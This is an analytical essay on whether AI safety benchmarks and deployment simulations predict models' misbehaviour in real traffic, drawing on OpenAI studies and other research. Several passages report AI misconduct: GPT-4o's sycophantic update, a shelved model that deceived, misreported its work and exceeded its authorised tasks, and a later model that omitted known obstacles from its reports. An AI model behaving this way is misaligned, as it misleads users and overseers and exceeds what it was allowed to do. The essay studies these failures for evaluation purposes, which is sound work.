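Across all 60 pairs, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. This is weaker evidence of predictive validity than it appears, because most of the correlation could come from knowing that some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. With GPT-5.4, for example, the judge flagged fabricated facts 70 times as often as extremism. A forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

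For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the measured rates, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

A more demanding check compares the change that the simulation predicted from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 with the change that occurred. The correlation between the two is 0.39 across the 20 categories, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Even these figures may somewhat overstate the simulation's accuracy, because both changes start from the same GPT-5.2 rate and a random error in that rate moves them in the same direction.

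Rates also change while a single model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. A forecast of the rate after release therefore depends on which weeks are counted.

### How a conventional safety test performed

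Williams and colleagues also checked forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used. It consists of real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave, and OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The test works like an ordinary safety benchmark, so this comparison is the most relevant to whether a benchmark score predicts behaviour in use.

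The researchers checked whether each method had predicted the right direction of change for nine content categories and three changes of model, making 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the change was at least 1.5×, deployment simulation was right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the percentages without mentioning that they came from only 13 cases.

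Three of the test's six errors were on extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts. With all scores at zero, the test predicted no change, while the real rate rose or fell. It is reasonable to count these as errors because the test missed a real change, but they were caused by saturation, which harder prompts might fix. In the ten cases where the test did predict a direction, it was right seven times and the simulation nine times.

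The 92% is the share of actual large changes that the method predicted, and a developer can't know which changes those are until after release. Before release, the developer needs to know how likely a predicted large change is to happen. In the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases and was right about the direction in 10 (83%). Another of its forecasts fell just short of the threshold and was wrong. Challenging Prompts showed a change of at least 1.5× in 17 cases and was right about the direction in 13 (76%). These rates are close, and there are too few cases to tell whether either method is better by this measure.

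The test was much worse at predicting how common a misbehaviour would be. The table compares its results with real traffic for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Flagged replies per 100,000 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
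| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, but the judge flagged harassment in only 0.06% of its replies in real use. A gap is expected, because the prompts were selected for causing failures. The test also put the categories in the wrong order, since GPT-5.4 failed three times as often on harassment as on sexual content but produced more disallowed sexual content than harassment in real use. Failures on non-violent wrongdoing fell to zero in the test but by only 14% in real use.

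Researchers can convert test scores into predicted rates of behaviour after release by studying how the two were related in earlier models. Williams and colleagues did this separately for each category, but had only three earlier models to work from. Their forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000, compared with a measured rate of 11.4. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047. The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

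Neither method replaces the other. Challenging Prompts was built to find out how a model behaves in difficult cases, and a test can do this well without predicting how often such cases arise. OpenAI still uses Challenging Prompts and included a section on the results in its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

### The same judge before and after release

GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated and real replies. Using one judge makes the comparison fair, since a stricter judge after release could make a good forecast look bad. But it also means an accurate forecast is no evidence that the labels are correct.

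Suppose the judge misses half of all harassing replies and never flags any other reply. If the true rate is 100 per 100,000, a perfect simulation scored by this judge forecasts 50, and the judge also measures 50 after release. The forecast appears exactly right because it correctly predicts how many replies the judge will flag, but users receive twice that many harassing replies.

Constant errors can also hide a change. Suppose another judge catches every hateful reply but wrongly flags 40 harmless ones per 100,000 replies. If the true rate of hateful replies rises from 5 to 20 per 100,000, the flagged rate rises from 45 to 60. Hateful replies have become four times as common, but the flagged rate has grown by a factor of only 1.3, which is too small to count among the large changes and would make a forecast of no change look fairly good.

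At such low rates, very few false alarms can cause this problem. Wrongly flagging 0.005% of harmless replies would account for all of GPT-5.4's flags for extremism. Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect. Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, the judge counts a false statement as a fabricated fact if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If a future model stopped writing down such thoughts, the measured rate could fall both before and after release, and the forecast would still be accurate.

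### A version for outside evaluators

Only the developer has a model's real conversations, so outsiders can't run the simulation in this form. Williams and colleagues therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations shared by people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to their release. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

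The average error was 2.44× with WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75× with conversations from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversations that anyone can download therefore provide some information about deployment, but predictions based on them would often pick the wrong model.

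Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between misbehaviour rates on WildChat and real-world rates. That correlation could arise simply because some misbehaviours are more common than others, so they also ranked the models within each category of misbehaviour. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is better evidence than the overall correlation that the method can compare models, though each ranking contained at most five models.

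The paper calls the predictions "surprisingly accurate", and they are surprising given the age of the conversations, but the range of error is still wide for an auditor. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

WildChat worked worst for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. In six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of this gap, because the reported average error is only 3.6× for a group of eight categories that includes all six. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of WildChat's conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

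Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is convergent evidence, since two very different sets of conversations gave nearly the same order, but it doesn't show predictive validity, because nobody compared either ranking with the other companies' real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly reflect ordinary failings, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare, severe misbehaviour that Petri was designed to find.

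They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. When they repeated the ranking with a second judge, the order hardly changed, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, which might have the same bias.

### Other comparisons with real traffic

Few published studies since 2025 appear to compare safety scores with production data. Developers can make the comparison privately, but outsiders rarely have the data. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one company, which built the models, ran the tests and measured the outcomes.

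OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also briefly compares how often models respect warnings in tests and in production. Some models that often reasoned about how they were being overseen respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test seems to have ranked models usefully even though its rates were wrong. OpenAI's summary gives no correlation or number of models, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

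### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also do well on tests before release and still have a problem that none of them measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

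OpenAI's offline evaluations of an update to GPT-4o, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of real users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests in its release process measured it. Given the positive results, the company released the update despite the testers' unease.

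By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it added that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

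The release process had no sycophancy benchmark, so this case doesn't show one forecasting badly. The mistake was to treat good scores on other traits as evidence about sycophancy, which nobody had measured.

The user trial's failure is more instructive because the trial avoided most of the differences between tests and real use: real people used the real product for their own purposes. But the trial recorded only what they preferred and how they used the model, and people may like a model because it flatters them. Thousands of users could correctly report that they preferred the new version, and their agreement would still be poor evidence that it was good for them.

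One case can't show that companies should trust their testers' instincts over their numbers, particularly a case that became known because the release went wrong. Testers may also have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out well. OpenAI drew a more modest lesson and said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user trials look good.

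Deployment simulation might have caught the sycophancy problem, because the old conversations would have included people asking for personal advice. But its 20 categories do not include sycophancy, though emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions overlap with it. So the automated audit would have had to flag excessive agreement as a new misbehaviour, and no published test shows whether it would.

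### Restriction of range

GPT-4o at least reached users, so its failure became visible. When a model does badly enough in testing, the developer usually withholds or changes it, so nobody can observe how the original would have behaved in use. Any comparison of test scores with behaviour in deployment therefore leaves out the models with the worst scores, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

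On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own testing and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

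There are no production data from a public release of this model to show whether the tests prevented a great deal of trouble or exaggerated how often it would deceive real users. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. If one of those versions behaves well after release, its record will be for the retrained model, not the one that failed the tests.

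OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, for a new version that it did release to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Someone comparing test scores with behaviour after release could therefore use GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored similarly on most tests, but not the unreleased model between them, which scored differently.

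Releasing only the models that score well on a test weakens the observed correlation between score and misbehaviour, even if the test is good. Suppose a company builds ten models with refusal scores from 50% to 95% and releases only the four that score at least 85%. Those four are so similar that differences in their users and software may affect misbehaviour more than differences in their scores. The correlation among the released models could then be close to zero, although the test correctly screened out the six worst.

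The standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been across all the models:

corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among released models, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidate models divided by the standard deviation among released ones. Suppose r is 0.3 and u is 2. The numerator is then 0.6, the denominator is the square root of 1.27, or about 1.13, and the corrected correlation is about 0.53. The score would account for about 28% of the variation in misbehaviour across all candidates, compared with 9% among released models.

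Outsiders seldom see the scores of withheld models, so they usually have to guess u to apply the correction. A u of 1.5 would give a corrected correlation of 0.43, and a u of 3 would give 0.69. The formula also assumes that the company selected models by this score and that the same straight-line relationship holds for the models it withheld. A model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra might not fit a line drawn through better-behaved models.

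The formula also can't make up for a lack of data. With ten released models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.78. Correcting both ends with u = 2 gives a range from −0.66 to 0.93, so the test could rank models backwards or predict their behaviour almost perfectly. Restriction of range is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a test because of a weak correlation among released models, but it isn't evidence that the test works.

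Deployment simulation has the same difficulty, because if it forecasts a high rate of deception and the developer retrains the model in response, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Researchers can check forecasts only for models that the developer was willing to release, so the results may be a poor guide to how well the method works on a model that behaves much worse.

The formula also doesn't account for changes made to a model before release. According to passages thezvi quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI adjusted how both new models refuse high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. If the adjustment also works in real use, the original poor result will look like a false alarm when compared with later traffic, even though it led OpenAI to fix the problem.

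## Validation that would support a claim about deployment

OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real traffic tests one kind of claim about deployment. Other claims need other evidence, and the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a general method for identifying it. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he treats validation as an argument. The people who use a test first state exactly what they conclude from its scores and list every inference between the scores and that conclusion. They then look for evidence on each inference, concentrating on those most likely to fail.

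Suppose a college uses an algebra test to decide which students need a remedial course before calculus. It infers that the marks are right, that students would score about the same on other questions, that calculus requires the algebra in the test, and that weak students do better if they take the remedial course first. Agreement between two markers on every script supports only the first of these inferences. If the main doubt is whether the remedial course helps, hiring a third marker would not resolve it. The college could test that by sending some borderline students straight into calculus and comparing their grades with those of similar students who took the remedial course first.

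### Five claims and the evidence they need

The table applies this method to five claims that people make on the basis of safety benchmarks.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The labels are reproducible | Matching labels from new raters who have only the written guidelines |
| The model refuses these prompts | Correct labels, repeated runs, and a record of the model version and settings |
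| Model A has more of a trait than model B | Items that cover the trait, and the same ranking with other items and formats |
| Misbehaviour occurs at rate r in traffic | A representative sample of traffic, and a judge whose error rates on that traffic are known |
| People are harmed less | Outcomes for people, compared with what would have happened otherwise |

A sentence such as "the model refuses 88% of harmful requests" could express the second claim or the fourth. A developer can remove the ambiguity by making the claim falsifiable, for example by predicting that between one and three weeks after release, at most two replies in 100,000 will contain a fraudulent message.

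Benchmarks often have strong evidence for one claim and very little for another. Yu and colleagues audited AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that government regulations or company policies prohibit. Its LLM judge had a kappa of 0.86 with human labels, but its refusal rates had no confidence intervals, and it made no allowance for differences between the test and real use. It fully met 7 of the 37 items on the audit's checklist and partly met another 15.

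### Tests that need not forecast rates

Many benchmark developers could fairly object that they built a stress test and never meant it to predict behaviour in deployment. Williams and colleagues still call such tests crucial. Car makers likewise run crash tests to learn how cars fail, without using the results to predict how often accidents will happen on the road.

A stress test still needs some validation. If the label is correct, a single failure shows that the model can misbehave in that way, which may be enough to delay a release. A pass is informative only if the prompts are about as hard as those a determined attacker would write.

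A regression check compares a new version of a model with the previous one on the same items. Suppose engineers rerun the 200 prompts of the invented benchmark after an update. The new version passes four prompts that the old one failed, and fails 12 that the old one passed. If the update had no effect, random variation between runs would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The engineers have reason to investigate the 12 new failures, but not proof that the update caused them. They can run this check without knowing how often users send such prompts.

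This defence fails when a company uses the same score to reassure the public. Li and colleagues interviewed one developer who thought that companies often publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and another who worried that benchmarks could give model developers a false sense of safety. A company that cites a stress test as evidence that its users will rarely see harmful replies needs data from user traffic to support that claim.

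### Fresh raters from other populations

After new raters label the same responses using the written guidelines, the developer can calculate how often raters agree within the original group and within the new one, and how often the two groups' majority labels match.

Suppose each group agrees internally on 91% of the 200 responses, but their majority labels match on only 80%. The labels for the other 40 responses then depend on which group the developer hires. The developer can rescore the models with the new labels to see whether this matters. If every model's score falls by about eight points, the ranking stays the same and only claims about the level of safety need correcting. If the ranking changes, the developer can't say which model is safer without also saying which group's standard they used.

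The new raters should differ from the first group in ways that might affect their judgment. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same responses less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in them than liberal and White participants did. A second panel with the same mix of people as the first could reproduce a label that other groups would reject. For a fraud benchmark, bank staff, fraud investigators and people who have lost money to scams would be more useful than another batch of crowd workers.

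### Human labels on real traffic

The best way to check an LLM judge's accuracy on real conversations is to have people label a sample of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence their labels.

A simple random sample is inefficient when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 replies were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one harmful reply on average. It is better to sample separately from the 5,090 replies that the judge flagged and the 94,910 that it passed. If people label 500 of the flagged replies, they should find about nine harmful ones, which implies about 92 among all the flagged replies.

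Harmful replies are harder to count among those the judge passed. Only five of the 94,910 passed replies are harmful, so people who label a random sample of 2,000 will probably find none. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n replies is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none would therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which here is 0.15%, or about 140 harmful replies. After reading 2,500 conversations, the researchers would know fairly well how many harmful replies the judge caught but very little about how many it missed.

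Small checks of an LLM judge leave even more doubt about its accuracy. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and used an LLM judge to label all the responses. The judge gave exactly the same label as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true figure could plausibly be from 59% to 88%. The two differed mainly when the expert inferred something that the words did not state. Such errors may matter more in real traffic than on a benchmark with blunt prompts, since a teenager in distress may only hint at it.

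### Forecasts registered before release

A forecast is good evidence partly because others can see whether it turns out to be wrong. Williams and colleagues deposited their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the Open Science Framework, an online archive where researchers can register their plans. Their plan also fixed the categories of misbehaviour, the statistical tests and a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. Fixing the window in advance prevents a team from choosing the weeks that make its forecast look good.

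The plan also fixed a scoring rule. For a forecast rate p and K flagged replies in a sample of N, the penalty is:

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when p equals the observed rate, K/N. If a misbehaviour occurs 20 times in the sample and the forecast was 10, the penalty is about 3.9 above its minimum. If another misbehaviour occurs 200 times and the forecast was 100, the penalty is about 39 above its minimum. Both forecasts were half the observed count, but the error on the more common misbehaviour adds about ten times as much to the penalty.

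This rule is reasonable for testing overall accuracy, but it gives little weight to rare, severe faults, such as help with a violent attack. A developer most concerned about these faults could register separate tests for them, or weights for severity. The plan should also state what would count as failure. For instance, a company could promise to stop citing its forecasts for any category in which two forecasts in a row were wrong by more than a factor of three.

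### Weighting a benchmark by real use

Developers who can't replay real conversations might still estimate a rate from a benchmark. Yu and colleagues propose this formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They illustrate the method with refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the prevalence of each category in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The table shows their main example, Claude 3 Haiku. It is an old model, so its figures are only an illustration.

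| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The main table's results for violence and sexual content don't match the numbers beside them, which give (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, for violence and (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593, or about 0.0090, for sexual content. The paper's appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, with 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With those rates, the results would be about 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main table probably has both the rates and the results in the wrong rows.

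The mistake reverses the practical conclusion. The main text presents violence as the category with the most exposure, but with either set of refusal rates, the formula gives six to ten times as much exposure to sexual content as to violence. Most of that difference comes from how often the topics arise, since the refusal rates are similar.

Yu and colleagues say that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not for the total across categories. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of requests across the four categories and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. Their weighted failure rates add up to 2.0% for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. A company that chose between the two models by average refusal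 rate would pick the one with the higher estimated exposure.

The formula's main weakness is that it uses the prevalence of a topic in place of the prevalence of requests like those in the benchmark. Questions about contraception and requests for a love scene in a novel count towards the share of conversations with sexual content, but AIR 2024 contains requests that a policy prohibits. If only a tenth of the sexual conversations contained such requests, and the model handled the rest well, the estimate would fall from 0.0090 to 0.0009. The formula would also count a good answer about contraception as a failure, because the model didn't refuse.

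Classifying traffic by topic can also miss failures. A user might ask for help with an email to a colleague and receive a harassing draft, which the classifier could file under office work. It would be more accurate to divide traffic into kinds of request, estimate the model's failure rate on each kind, multiply each rate by that kind's share of traffic and add the results. To find the shares, raters would have to read a random sample of real requests and mark the ones that resemble the benchmark's prompts.

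AIR 2024's scoring adds a smaller error. The benchmark gives 1 point for a refusal, half a point for an ambiguous response and 0 for a harmful one, but its refusal rate counts only full refusals. Subtracting that rate from 1 therefore counts every ambiguous response as harmful.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they want to show a qualitative pattern, not estimate risk precisely. Their example still shows that similar refusal rates can imply very different amounts of exposure. Their suggestion that benchmark failure rates could serve as lower bounds on deployment risk is less convincing, because a model can fail hard prompts far more often than it misbehaves in ordinary use, as the results for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts showed.

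### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a sample of traffic will probably miss them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of 1 million conversations misses it is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. But in a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times a day.

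By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 1 million conversations shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per million. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic for their samples of 100,000 WildChat conversations, in which a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

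The rule assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample. A model that passes all 200 prompts on a benchmark could still fail up to 1.5% of similar prompts, and the result gives no upper bound for other kinds of prompt.

Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour requires the further assumption that the audit would notice them. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Before examining GPT-5.4's traffic, they registered the hypothesis that it contained no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of samples. Even with ten new kinds,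 the chance of missing at least one would be no more than 5%.

The audit found nothing new, as predicted. How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit detects every behaviour that occurs as few as ten times. Its one known success, calculator hacking, was much more common than that, so it is little evidence that the audit would detect behaviours near the threshold.

### Weighted sampling

Researchers can find more of the rare failures by oversampling the conversations in which they expect trouble, then correcting for the oversampling when they estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of their method.

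Suppose 10 million conversations contain 100 failures. A classifier marks 1% of the conversations as risky, perhaps because they mention banks and links, and 80 of the failures are among them. A simple random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one failure on average and none at all 37% of the time. The researchers could instead take half of their sample from the risky conversations and half from the rest:

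| | Risky conversations | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Failures | 80 | 20 |
| Sample | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures expected in the sample | 40 | 0.1 |
| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 2 | 198 |

The weighted sample would contain about 40 failures, which is enough to study what goes wrong. Each one represents two conversations, so the researchers would estimate about 80 failures among the risky conversations.

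The method works less well for the 20 failures that the classifier missed. About 90% of the time, the sample of other conversations would contain none of them, so the estimate would be zero. By the 3/n rule, there could still be almost 600 failures. In most of the remaining cases, the sample would contain one failure and the estimate would be 198. The estimate would be right on average, but any single estimate could be badly wrong.

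Weighted sampling therefore finds failures where researchers already suspect them. It also can't find a failure that no conversation in the data would trigger. For example, if a new model can send text messages by itself and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no requests to send 10,000 of them. Williams and colleagues make the same point about new abilities and conclude that developers should also invest in other methods aimed at rare risks. The designers of a stress test can invent a request that no user has made.

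### From misbehaviour to harm

To show that people come to less harm, a developer needs data about people. It could start with complaints and incident reports, and trace each one to the conversation behind it. For fraudulent messages, a bank could collect scam texts that customers report and ask the developer to search its logs for them. Each match would connect a model's reply to an attempted fraud, and perhaps to a loss. The developer could then check whether its benchmark and its judge would have flagged the replies that did damage.

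Complaint counts are hard to interpret alone. They can rise because harm has increased, the product has more users or the company has added a report button. They can also miss harm, since many scam victims will never learn that a model wrote the message.

A randomised release gives a better comparison. The company randomly assigns users to the new model or the old one, then compares what happens to each group. If one user in 10,000 suffers a particular harm under the old model, the company would need about 470,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model halves it. This works only if the harm falls on the users. Fraudulent texts mostly hurt people who never used the model, so the company would also have to trace losses among recipients.

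When no such data exist, researchers can multiply rough estimates of each step from a failure to a loss. Yu and colleagues do this for a platform with 1,000 daily users that might reproduce copyrighted text:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.65 million |
| Share that are attempts to get round the model's copyright safeguards | 1% |
| Failure rate on such attempts, from HarmBench | 0.6% |
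| Failures that lead to legal liability | 0.2% |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. The paper presents this as an illustration of the method, and several of the inputs are stand-ins. The 1% is the share of WildChat made up of jailbreak attempts on any subject. The 0.2% is the ratio of copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, though most text that a model reproduces in a private chat probably never leads to a notice.

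The damages figure is also unsuitable for calculating an expected loss. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical award, but the expected loss depends on the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise a great deal. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies an ordinary average of about $400,000, which raises the annual estimate to about $175,000. The calculation is still useful for showing which numbers matter most, but it can't show that one model causes less harm than another.

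Yu and colleagues' mental health benchmark has a similar limit. For scenarios involving suicide attempts, they estimate about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT accounts for 59% of use and Claude for 3%. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimate could help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but it isn't evidence that a teenager would be safer with Claude. Yu and colleagues state that their measure doesn't estimate how many people are harmed.

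### Who can do this work

Most of these methods require access to private conversations, and privacy rules limit how even the companies that hold them can use them. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and conversations from people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. If people tend to use those settings for requests they want to keep private, the sample may contain too few of the riskiest requests. Outside researchers usually have only public substitutes such as WildChat.

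An outside auditor could do part of the work without reading any conversations, by writing the judge's instructions, choosing the measurement weeks at random and receiving only the counts. But someone would have to read real replies to measure the judge's errors, so the auditor would need either supervised access to those replies or a reason to trust the company's own labellers.

Official guidance so far concentrates on earlier steps. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft guide to benchmark testing. The voluntary guide aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other behaviour, according to the passage quoted in Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*.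 The Princeton researchers asked NIST to widen that scope. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by the end of November 2026.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results from the scope of its best-practice document. Evaluators who follow the document may run their tests well, but they will need other guidance to decide which claims the scores support.

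Li and colleagues suggest that NIST, which already works with both academics and companies, could also tell benchmark developers how companies use their benchmarks. A developer who learned that a benchmark had failed to predict complaints would at least know that it needed revision.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators could in principle see logs, training data and internal tests that outsiders cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model.

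Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

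On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Evaluators' freedom to publish is essential to studies of predictive validity, because readers can't judge a set of forecasts if a company can withhold the ones that turned out wrong.

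OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Part of the work concerns models that OpenAI uses internally. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its access.

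Critics said the programme fell short of the pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement did not meet the commitment to employee-level access.

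Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to the question of validity. For six weeks, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. This could produce independent evidence about what the tests measure. But none of the four assessments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* compares test scores with misbehaviour in public traffic. Six weeks would also be tight for such a comparison. To leave time for the measurement window that OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, Transluce would have to register its forecasts and OpenAI would have to release the model within the first three weeks.
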